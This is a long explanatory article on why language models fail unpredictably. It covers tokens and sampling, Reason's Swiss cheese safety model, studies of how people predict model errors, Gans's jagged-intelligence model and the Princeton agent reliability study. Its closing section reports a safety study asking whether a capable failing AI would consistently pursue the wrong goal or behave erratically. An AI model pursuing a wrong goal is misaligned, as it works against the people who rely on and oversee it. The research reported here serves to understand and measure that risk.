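# Why capable language models fail unpredictably, and whether scaffolding and verification can fix it

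## What does it mean to call a model's abilities "Swiss cheese"?

Large language models, the computer programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, work by continuing text. People use them to answer questions, write software and prove theorems. A model can do well on most tasks, including very hard ones, and still fail at something a child could do. "Swiss cheese" capability and "jagged intelligence" both refer to this pattern, in which failures are scattered and a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict them.

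The best-known examples are almost silly. For a long time the leading models answered that the word "strawberry" contains two r's. In July 2024 a state-of-the-art model ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a lecture for a general audience, went through both cases and remarked that models of the same period could solve Olympiad mathematics problems. (Karpathy was a founding researcher at OpenAI and later worked at Tesla.)

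In a third example, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school students, in the summer of 2025. A few months later, The Indian Express reported, the software engineer Anuradha Weeraman told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would have left the car at home.

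A version with a car wash spread on social media in February 2026. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four assistants in the original post recommended walking. Felix Wunderlich then put the question once to each of 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one gateway, and 42 answered "walk" (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). The question is slightly harder than it looks, since only 71.5% of 10,000 people chose driving when given the same two options. Still, few people would have guessed that the models would do worse than humans. Newer models were split in a later Opper poll, where Claude Fable 5 answered "drive" and Grok 4.3 answered "walk".

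### How a model produces text

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and replaces each one with a number. An algorithm builds the list of possible tokens by starting with the 256 possible byte values and repeatedly merging a pair that often occurs side by side into a new symbol. GPT-4's list has 100,277 entries, and Karpathy showed that it splits "hello world" into two tokens and "Ubiquitous" into three. The model therefore receives the letters inside a word only indirectly, which is partly why models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry".

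For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every entry in its list. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. If $x$ is the user's question and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of an answer, the chance of getting exactly that answer is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

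Karpathy illustrated sampling with text from a web page that began "Viewing Single". The next word on the page was "Post", but a model might give 3% to "Post" and 4% to "Direction", and in his example it sampled "Article". Each sampled word changes the text from which the model computes the next probabilities, so two runs on the same question can diverge widely. When Karpathy asked ChatGPT whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger, it first answered 9.11 and then explained why 9.11 was smaller. On a second try, it gave the wrong answer and didn't reverse it.

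The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set in stages. In pretraining, developers start with random values, take a stretch of text, and compare the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next. They then adjust the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. They repeat this across an enormous body of text. FineWeb, a public collection from the company Hugging Face, holds about 15 trillion tokens. The resulting model imitates internet documents and is not especially likely to answer a question.

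The model learns that habit in post-training. Developers first repeat the same procedure on conversations in which people, now with a lot of help from models, have written good replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and the developers adjust its parameters to favour the attempts that ended well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the attempts, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running code against tests. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports Karpathy's view that this kind of training is efficient only where automatic feedback exists. There is plenty of it in mathematics and programming but very little for advice about errands, which may be one source of the unevenness.

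The parameters stay fixed after training. When a user corrects a mistake, the correction changes only the text of that conversation, and the next one starts from the same parameters.

Most people use a model through a scaffold (or harness), the software around it that supplies context, tools, memory, loops and checks. Karpathy pasted a long row of dots into ChatGPT and asked how many there were. It answered 161. When he added "Use code", the model wrote a short Python program, the scaffold ran it, and the result was 177, which was correct. The model's parameters were the same both times, but the second time a program did the counting.

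A verifier is any part of a scaffold that accepts or rejects a model's output, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model. A false positive occurs when a verifier accepts a wrong output.

### Where the words come from

The term "jagged" came before "Swiss cheese". *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; first released as a working paper in September 2023) reports an experiment in which 758 management consultants did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. The paper describes a boundary between tasks where AI assistance improves people's work and tasks where it makes their work worse. The boundary is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant can lie on opposite sides.

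On 25 July 2024 Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" as his own coinage, with 9.11 and 9.9 as the example. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and within half an hour Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. Garson O'Toole (2026), who reconstructed the exchange in *Phrase*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, thinks the paper probably inspired the phrase.

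The meaning shifted, though. Dell'Acqua and colleagues were writing about people who work with AI, while Karpathy was writing about the model by itself. How well a model does a task can differ from how much it helps the person using it. A model may get a task wrong and still help a consultant who notices the error, or get most of a task right and mislead a consultant who misses the rest. Karpathy compared models with human minds. In the longer text of his post, which the newsletter Latent Space reprinted, he wrote that a person's abilities are highly correlated and improve together. Someone who can do Olympiad mathematics can nearly always compare two decimals, but a model's success at the harder task is much weaker evidence that it can do the easier one.

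In his February 2025 lecture, Karpathy described a "Swiss cheese model of LLM capabilities", in which models are extremely good across many disciplines but "fail almost randomly in some unique cases". He said the 9.11 question was one hole and there were many more. He advised his listeners to use models for inspiration and first drafts, check their work, and stay responsible for the result.

### The older Swiss cheese

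Safety researchers had already used the same image for decades to describe something else. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article by the psychologist James Reason in the British Medical Journal, treats a hospital or a nuclear plant as a row of defences. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns. Others depend on surgeons, pilots or control-room operators, or on written procedures. Each defence is a slice of cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A single hole seldom hurts anyone because the next slice stops the hazard. Harm occurs when holes in many slices line up for a moment.

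In *Good and bad reasons*, Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) trace the picture to an evening in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason added the holes. The planes came from "defence in depth", the nuclear industry's practice of placing safeguards one behind another. Rob Lee suggested comparing the picture to Swiss cheese a few years later.

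Karpathy's metaphor has only one slice. A hole is a task the language model fails at, so a user who happens on that task gets a wrong answer immediately. In Reason's model, a hole is a weakness in one of several barriers, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

Both pictures apply once somebody stacks checks around a model. The model is then the first slice, and a test suite, a second model and a human reader might be the next three. Suppose the model's output is wrong with probability $e$, a first check accepts a wrong output with probability $m_1$, and a second check accepts a wrong output that the first has already accepted with probability $m_2$. A wrong output gets past both checks with probability

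$$e \times m_1 \times m_2.$$

If, for illustration, $e$ is 5% and each check misses 10% of the errors that reach it, one output in 2,000 is wrong and gets through. But if the second check misses exactly the same errors as the first, $m_2$ is 1, the figure is one in 200, and the second check adds nothing. So the value of another check depends heavily on whether its holes line up with those of the earlier checks. In a second round of the car-wash test, Wunderlich ran each model ten times, and 33 of the 53 never answered "drive". A reviewer from that group would probably have approved another model's advice to walk, though he tested the models as answerers, and reviewing is a somewhat different job. A calculator that checks the comparison of 9.11 and 9.9 also has weaknesses, but they are unrelated to how a language model handles decimals.

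Reason's image also suggests two kinds of repair, plugging holes and adding slices, but people who use it don't always recognize both. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 health-care quality and safety professionals who said they knew the model well. About 89% agreed that plugging a hole makes a system safer, but only 32% agreed that adding a slice does. For language models, further training is an attempt to plug holes, while adding a verifier adds a slice.

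Reason distinguished two origins for the holes. Active failures are slips and violations by people working directly with the system. Their effects are usually short-lived, and their exact form is hard to predict. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers and managers. They can lie dormant for years, but they can also be found before they do damage. The operators at Chernobyl committed an active failure when they switched off safety systems, whereas a flaw in a plant's design would be a latent condition.

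This roughly parallels the difference between a model that fails occasionally on a task and one that fails every time because of something in its parameters. The parallel is limited, since Reason also insisted that human slips fall into recurrent patterns. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, he began studying error after he spooned cat food into a teapot. He was struck that the mistake was not random, because he had been doing two similar jobs at once.

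### Three problems under one name

Karpathy's "almost randomly" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that users cannot tell where the holes are, or that the model gets a task right on one run and wrong on the next. A hole may be in the same place every time even if users cannot guess where it is. Dell'Acqua and colleagues do describe jaggedness as a systematic mismatch between what AI can do and what people expect of it.

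A repeatable failure is one that recurs whenever the same model gets the same task. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 20 separate trials, with no other instructions, and got the wrong answer every time. The instructions count as part of the task. When Jo added instructions to set out the situation and the goal before answering, the model was right in 85% of trials, so it had the knowledge it needed. Even a long run of failures doesn't prove that a model always fails. A model with a true success rate of 14% would still fail 20 times in a row about one time in 20, and a model with a rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about as often.

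A random failure appears in some runs of a task and not in others. In Wunderlich's ten-run test, GPT-5 was right seven times and Gemini 2.5 Pro four times, with the same wording each time. Fifteen of the 53 models were right in some runs and wrong in others, and only five were right every time. The same question can therefore be a repeatable failure for one model and a random failure for another, and a single trial is not enough to tell which. GLM-4.7, for example, failed its single trial and then got six out of ten.

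A plausible falsehood, or hallucination, is a different sort of category because it concerns how an error looks rather than how often it recurs. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe "incorrect but plausible results." A program that crashes has obviously failed, whereas a wrong answer of "161 dots" looks just like a correct count. A plausible falsehood may be repeatable, if a model gives the same wrong date for a battle on every run, or random, if the date keeps changing. Asking again would expose the changing date, but a user can catch the constant one only by consulting something other than the model.

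A right answer can also come with plausible but faulty reasoning. Perplexity's model Sonar passed Wunderlich's single trial by arguing that walking burns calories, that food production takes energy, and that driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. A verifier that checked only the final word would have accepted this. In each of the ten runs that followed, Sonar made the same argument but concluded "walk".

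## Can people tell in advance where a model will fail?

A teacher who sees a pupil solve a quadratic equation rarely checks whether the pupil can add, because people's abilities tend to improve together, as Karpathy noted. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this reasoning the "ability model". In this model, a person has one level of ability in the subject, each task has one level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Standardised tests rest on the same assumptions.

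Suppose a strong pupil gets 99% of easy sums and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak pupil gets 90% and 10%. A correct answer to a hard sum is then six times as likely from the strong pupil, and a mistake on an easy sum is ten times as likely from the weak one. A correct answer to an easy sum is almost no evidence either way. These inferences assume that tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone. If the order is different for a model than for people, a mistake on a task that people find easy is no longer a sign that the model is generally weak.

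### Do a model's errors follow human difficulty?

Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. But it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, and difficulty for humans explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results.

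Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found a much closer relation between the difficulty people expect and models' accuracy. They tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA series, on addition, anagrams, the geography of cities, science, and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. They rated each question's difficulty by the percentage of people whom others would expect to fail it. Accuracy fell clearly as difficulty rose in nearly every case.

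Models still made mistakes on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved over GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. Science was an exception, since GPT-4 was almost perfect there up to medium difficulty. Users also had less warning that a model might fail. The oldest models often produced nothing that could count as an answer, whereas the newer ones nearly always answered and didn't decline more often as questions got harder.

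The two results probably differ because Zhou and colleagues tested a wider range of difficulty. Their questions went up to sums with 100-digit numbers, which are far harder than anything in a school test. Over a range that wide, how hard people find a question roughly predicts how often a model will fail, but it doesn't identify which easy questions the model will get wrong.

Newer models' failures still don't clearly match what people find difficult. *HUME* (2025) compares people and models on 19 combinations of task and language. The rank correlation between human scores and GPT-5's was 0.47, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 no relation. The average for nine models was 0.52, so GPT-5, though more capable, was no closer to the human order than the average model. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 19 points, and each point is a whole task rather than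 a single question. Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of examples of the old problems in 2024 models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples can't show how common a problem is.

A developer who wanted to use difficulty ratings to warn users would need to get those ratings from people. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* describes a study in which models consistently underestimated how hard questions were for people and agreed more with each other than with the human data.

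### How well do people predict a model's failures?

Dreyfuss and Raux paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on the mathematics questions and 222 others to predict a randomly chosen person's. For every ten-point rise in the questions' difficulty for humans, the estimates fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate hardly changed, so participants still gave too much weight to human difficulty when predicting its performance. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy question than after seeing it fail a hard one, as they would with a pupil.

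Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 predictions across 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would get a question right, saw how it had handled a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on these replies, used it to estimate people's beliefs about other questions, and compared those estimates with the answers eight models gave.

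The simplest score is the average probability people gave to what actually happened. Someone who always said "fifty-fifty" would score 50%. People's estimated scores ranged from 47% when predicting Alpaca, a small model, to 57% when predicting GPT-4, so seeing one example of a model's work helped them little in predicting the next.

Vafa and colleagues also scored the models for cautious users, who rely on a model only when they are at least 99% sure of it. Wrong answers then carry nearly all the weight, and GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence, but such a small gap on a test with 500 pairs of questions is weak evidence that larger models are worse in this respect. The low scores for every model matter more, because they imply that people would have put the chance of success at roughly 60% on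 questions the models got wrong.

A better model could in principle do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Users soon learn to give the weaker model only arithmetic. If they decide that the stronger model can do all mathematics, they also give it single-variable calculus problems and get wrong answers.

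Experience with a model helps somewhat. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants assigned 60 questions, one at a time, to a person or an AI and saw each result. The questions came in two colours, and people got 78% of one colour right and 23% of the other, while the AI got 66% of both. The best policy was to split the questions by colour, which would yield 14.4 correct answers on a final 20 questions, against 13.2 for using the AI throughout. Only 55% of participants chose to split when the AI had a name and typed out its replies like a chatbot, compared with 73% when the experimenters presented it as a plain black box. Ordinary users have a harder problem, since their tasks aren't already sorted into types. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that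 they aren't.

People can also give up on a good system too early. Dewey, a chatbot for questions about pregnancy and children, gave mostly good answers, but Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some useless ones. Of the parents who saw answers that no sensible person would give, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw equally useless but more understandable answers.

### The consultants' experiment

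Survey respondents have little at stake when they make predictions, but the 758 consultants in the jagged-frontier experiment had part of their bonuses at stake and worked on tasks from their own trade. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave about two-thirds of them the April 2023 version of GPT-4.

Half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more steps and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders gave their work an average of 5.7 to 5.9 out of ten, compared with 4.4 for consultants without GPT-4.

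The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer, although a spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary. GPT-4 tended to miss those details when a user simply pasted in the material. The right brand was chosen by 84.5% of the consultants who worked alone, 70.6% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short course on how to use it. On average, the two GPT-4 groups scored 19 percentage points lower than the consultants who worked alone. The course may have lowered accuracy, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

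Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the GPT-4 users' recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong. A manager reading them would have had little reason to suspect an error, and the consultants may not have noticed their errors either. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a recent finding that unreliable AI advice can make people three times less accurate and twice as confident.

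The experiment can't show how common such traps are, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately built this one and tested no other. The 19-point difference was measured with GPT-4 in 2023, and a newer model may well solve the brand case. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also went through several rounds of pretesting to make sure each set of tasks was on the intended side of the frontier. Even people trying to design a task that GPT-4 would fail had to run it to find out whether it did.

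### Gans's model of jagged intelligence

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers an economist's explanation of why a few unexpected failures can matter a lot even when a model is good on average. In its account, the main problem is that users can't see where the model will fail.

Gans arranges tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has a correct answer, which is a number. The answers to two tasks differ by a random amount whose variance equals the distance between them, so neighbouring tasks have related answers, but a small step can still change the answer sharply. The AI has the correct answers only at scattered points. For any task in between, it draws a straight line between the two nearest known answers and reads off a value, which is the best available guess. If the known points lie at distances $a$ and $b$ on either side of the task,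 the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{ab}{a+b}.$$

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. It averages $X/6$ over a gap of length $X$.

The user sees an overall measure of quality, such as a benchmark score, but not the known points or the error on the task at hand. Gans sets the value of using the AI at $1 - \sigma^2/q$ and of doing without it at zero, where $q$ is the largest squared error the user can tolerate, which is small for high-stakes work.

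He compares the known points to pylons and the guesses to planks laid between them. Suppose the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk over the long gaps, so the average gap underfoot is

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}.$$

Dividing by six gives an average squared error of 1.13. A benchmark that weighted every gap equally would give $5/6$, or 0.83. For a user with $q = 1$, the benchmark makes the AI look worth using, but relying on it for everything would do more harm than good. The table applies Gans's formulas to this bridge and to two ways of improving it.

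| Pylons | Value according to the benchmark | Value if used for every task | Value if used only where the error is tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps of 2 m and 8 m | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.24 |
| Twice as many pylons, gaps of 1 m and 4 m | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Same number, evenly spaced, gaps of 5 m | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

A user with a map of the original bridge would use the AI for tasks in the short gaps and at the ends of the long ones, about 43% of all tasks, and would benefit overall. The same user would be right to refuse the AI altogether without the map.

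Doubling the number of pylons, which is how Gans represents scale, makes the AI worth using everywhere, and the map then adds nothing in this example. In his full model, where the gaps vary at random, a map always adds something, but less and less as the number of pylons grows. Even after the doubling, 80% of tasks still fall in the long gaps, where the average error is still four times as high as in the short ones. If the user responds to the better AI by giving it tasks that tolerate only half as much error, the value of using it for everything returns to −0.13. Spacing the original pylons evenly, without adding any, also turns the loss into a gain.

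Gans's model is an illustration rather than a measurement. Real tasks don't lie on a line, and his result that scale leaves relative jaggedness unchanged follows from his assumption that scale shrinks all gaps in proportion. If developers find and fill the widest gaps first, the unevenness will shrink too. His model is more convincing about the value of knowing where the gaps are. Users can learn this from experience, but Gans shows that learning is slow when tasks vary in many ways at once, and a new release can make some of what they have learned out of date. A language model's stated confidence would give users some of the same information if it were accurate.

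### What unpredictability costs

Like many tools, AI is good at some jobs and bad at others, but with AI "we don't know which is which", Gans writes in The Straits Times article *How can we tell good AI from bad?*. Users who can't tell must either check every output or let some errors through.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them are wrong, and a reliable check takes five minutes. If the errors could be anywhere, finding them all takes about 83 hours, or a little over four hours per error. If they were all in a recognisable group of 100 outputs, it would take 25 minutes per error. Checking everything is therefore worthwhile only if preventing an average error is worth more than about four hours of work. For a list of product ideas it clearly isn't, so it makes sense to accept the errors. Structural calculations for a building are worth checking even if mistakes are rare. The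 Straits Times describes a working paper by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, who call tasks that are easy to automate but hard to check the "runaway risk zone".

Human checks are also less reliable than this arithmetic assumes. Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' answers were right. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only tasks on which participants seldom accepted wrong answers. Wout Schellaert, a co-author, concluded in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that supervision by users is not the solution, because people rely on models too much.

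As models improve, each remaining error takes longer to find. If checking an output takes five minutes, finding one error takes about four hours when 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, but nearly 42 hours when only two are. Many people would reasonably stop checking at that point, including some for whom two errors would be unacceptable.

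## Are the failures random or repeatable?

Two models can have the same accuracy but fail in different ways. Suppose model A always fails the same 10% of tasks and passes the rest, while model B has a 10% chance of failing any task each time it tries. Both score 90% on a single run. Over five runs of each task, A succeeds every time on 90% of the tasks, but B does so on only $0.9^5$, or about 59%.

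Users of model A can learn which tasks to avoid, and its developers can look for something the failed tasks have in common. Neither is possible with model B, because its failures aren't tied to particular tasks. However, retrying usually works for B, and a majority vote over several runs would remove most of its errors but none of A's.

Let $p$ be the chance that a model succeeds in one run of a particular task. If runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds (pass@k) is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the chance that all $k$ succeed (pass^k) is $p^k$. Both are then averaged over the tasks. Outcome consistency is the average of

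$$(2p-1)^2,$$

which is 1 for a task that the model always or never solves and 0 for one that it solves half the time. Model A scores 1 and model B scores $0.8^2$, or 0.64. Another useful figure is the chance that a second attempt succeeds after a failure. It equals the average of $p(1-p)$ divided by the average of $1-p$.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one run | 90% | 90% |
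| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Chance that a second attempt succeeds after a failure | 0% | 90% |

Real models fall between the two, and so do many tasks. A model usually fails a task with $p = 0.2$, but not always. Researchers can't observe $p$ directly, so they estimate it from a handful of runs. If four of five runs succeed, squaring 0.8 gives an estimate of 0.64 for pass^2, but this method overestimates on average. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses the standard correction, which is to calculate the fraction of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. Here that is six pairs out of ten, or 0.6.

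### Why identical requests can produce different outputs

Much of the variation between runs is deliberate, because the software normally draws each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. In practice, the same prompt can produce different text even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and the output should not vary.

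Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) name three causes in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, one of which is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ comes to 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ comes to 0.6. A model's probabilities depend on a huge number of such sums.

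The other two causes change the order in which numbers are added. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can make the chips divide up the work differently. Parts of a calculation that run in parallel also don't always finish in the same order.

These differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. Long answers contain more of these near-ties than short ones.

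Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, can fail randomly because of their own sampling or because of something outside the model. For example, a search engine may return different results an hour later, or a web page may fail to load.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA contains 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

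The protocol called for five runs of each task, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, have no such setting. The team then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of each prompt, with faults in the tools, and with changes to data formats, such as a different date format. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

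Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency is low for all the models, and that agents often fail at tasks they are able to solve. Consistency scores on GAIA ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, according to the project's leaderboard, *Benchmark: GAIA*. A high score does not mean that an agent is usually right. An agent that got 79.2% of the answers right scored 0.84, and so did one that got 12.9% right, which was consistent mainly because it kept failing.

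An agent's consistency and accuracy together show more clearly whether its failures are random or repeatable. If we assume that runs are independent and allow for their small number, the two scores imply that a second attempt after a failure would succeed about a quarter of the time for the more accurate agent and about 6% of the time for the weaker one. GPT-5.5 has the highest figure, somewhat over a third. (*Agent: GPT-5.5* gives its accuracy on GAIA as 62.8%, and its outcome consistency was 0.60.) So all 15 agents were closer to model A than to model B on GAIA, and most of their failures would have recurred on a second attempt.

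The failures still involve plenty of randomness. If GPT-5.5 tried an average GAIA question twice, it would succeed at least once about three-quarters of the time, but on both attempts only about half the time. A customer who sees one successful demonstration could easily overestimate the model's reliability.

Some apparently repeatable failures may also come from errors in the benchmark. An agent that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong answer key is marked wrong every time. Rabanser and colleagues removed the known errors from τ-bench but used GAIA's questions unchanged.

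The agents tended to use the same mix of actions from run to run but in a different order, which Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". The cost of a task also varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

#### Rewording and faults

The rewordings imitated the way people type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. A question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" On GAIA, the agents kept between 66% and 100% of their original accuracy. The agent with the best overall reliability score kept 77%, so its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, so some of the loss may come from details it left out.

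Rewording generally did less harm on τ-bench than on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because only a few sequences of actions make sense on τ-bench, whereas on GAIA a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a different search.

When a model is sensitive to wording, a failure that repeats with exactly the same prompt can look random to someone who words the request differently each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, failed the plain car-wash question in all 20 of Jo's trials but usually succeeded with extra instructions.

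Tool faults seemed to matter much less, but the test was mild. Fourteen of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy on GAIA when the researchers injected faults into 20% of tool calls. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with rewording. However, in the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with chances of recovery of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 10% of the faults, or 2% of all calls, would reach the agent.

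#### Confidence

An agent's confidence could in principle give Gans's users the map of gaps they lack, but it would need two properties, calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the actual success rate, so that tasks rated at 80% succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the fraction of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, which would be about 0.5 if confidence were random.

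If models A and B both stated 90% confidence on every task, both would be perfectly calibrated, but their confidence would not help find the errors. Model A could learn to give low ratings to the tasks it fails, because it fails the same ones every time. No forecast made before a run could identify model B's failures, which occur at random, though B might still notice a mistake by checking its finished work.

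Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, from 0.57 in *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 0.72 in *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. On GAIA it stagnated, and some of the latest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on GAIA had the lowest discrimination, at 0.57, so checking only its least confident answers would have missed many of the wrong ones.

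#### How much did reliability improve?

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. They find that it improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. They also report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

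Part of this result comes from how the score is designed. It is meant to be independent of accuracy, so failing every time earns as much credit as succeeding every time. Early models that failed most tasks therefore started with fairly high consistency and had little room to improve. *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model, from March 2024, an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had 79.5% and 0.83. The gain in consistency is small, but most users would call the change a large improvement in reliability, because the scores imply that the chance of two successes in a row on an average task rose from about one in eight to nearly three in four.

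The study has other limits. The team used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and a different one might have produced quite different reliability scores. The team plans to test more advanced scaffolds such as Claude Code. The τ-bench scores are based on only 26 tasks, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points. The team also ran the agents at temperature zero, which may make them look more consistent than they are in ordinary use, where developers often choose a higher temperature because it improves accuracy.

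### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the same question from concerns about AI safety. They wanted to know whether a very capable AI that fails would consistently pursue the wrong goal or would behave erratically, like a "hot mess". They split a model's error into a part that is the same in every run and a part that changes between runs:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

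On a pass-or-fail task that a model passes with probability $p$, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Model B's error of 0.10 is therefore 0.01 squared bias and 0.09 variance, while model A's error comes entirely from bias. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". On pass-or-fail tasks, this share equals the chance that a second attempt succeeds after a failure, which is 90% for B and zero for A.

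For multiple-choice questions, they applied a similar formula to the probabilities that models assigned to each option. This distinguishes a model that chooses the same wrong option every time, which has high bias, from one that chooses a different wrong option each time, which has high variance. Outcome consistency, the Princeton measure, would treat both as perfectly consistent failures.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real software and unit tests check the result. The researchers generally collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they also changed the example questions in the prompt between samples, so some of the variance there reflects different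 prompts rather than different runs of the same prompt.

#### Longer reasoning

The variance share was higher on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions, across all the models and kinds of task. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues also split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. The longer half had a clearly higher variance share, even though accuracy was nearly the same in both halves. On SWE-bench, runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

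This doesn't prove that length causes the inconsistency, since going wrong may itself make a run longer. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that extra reasoning isn't harmful in itself.

#### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy.

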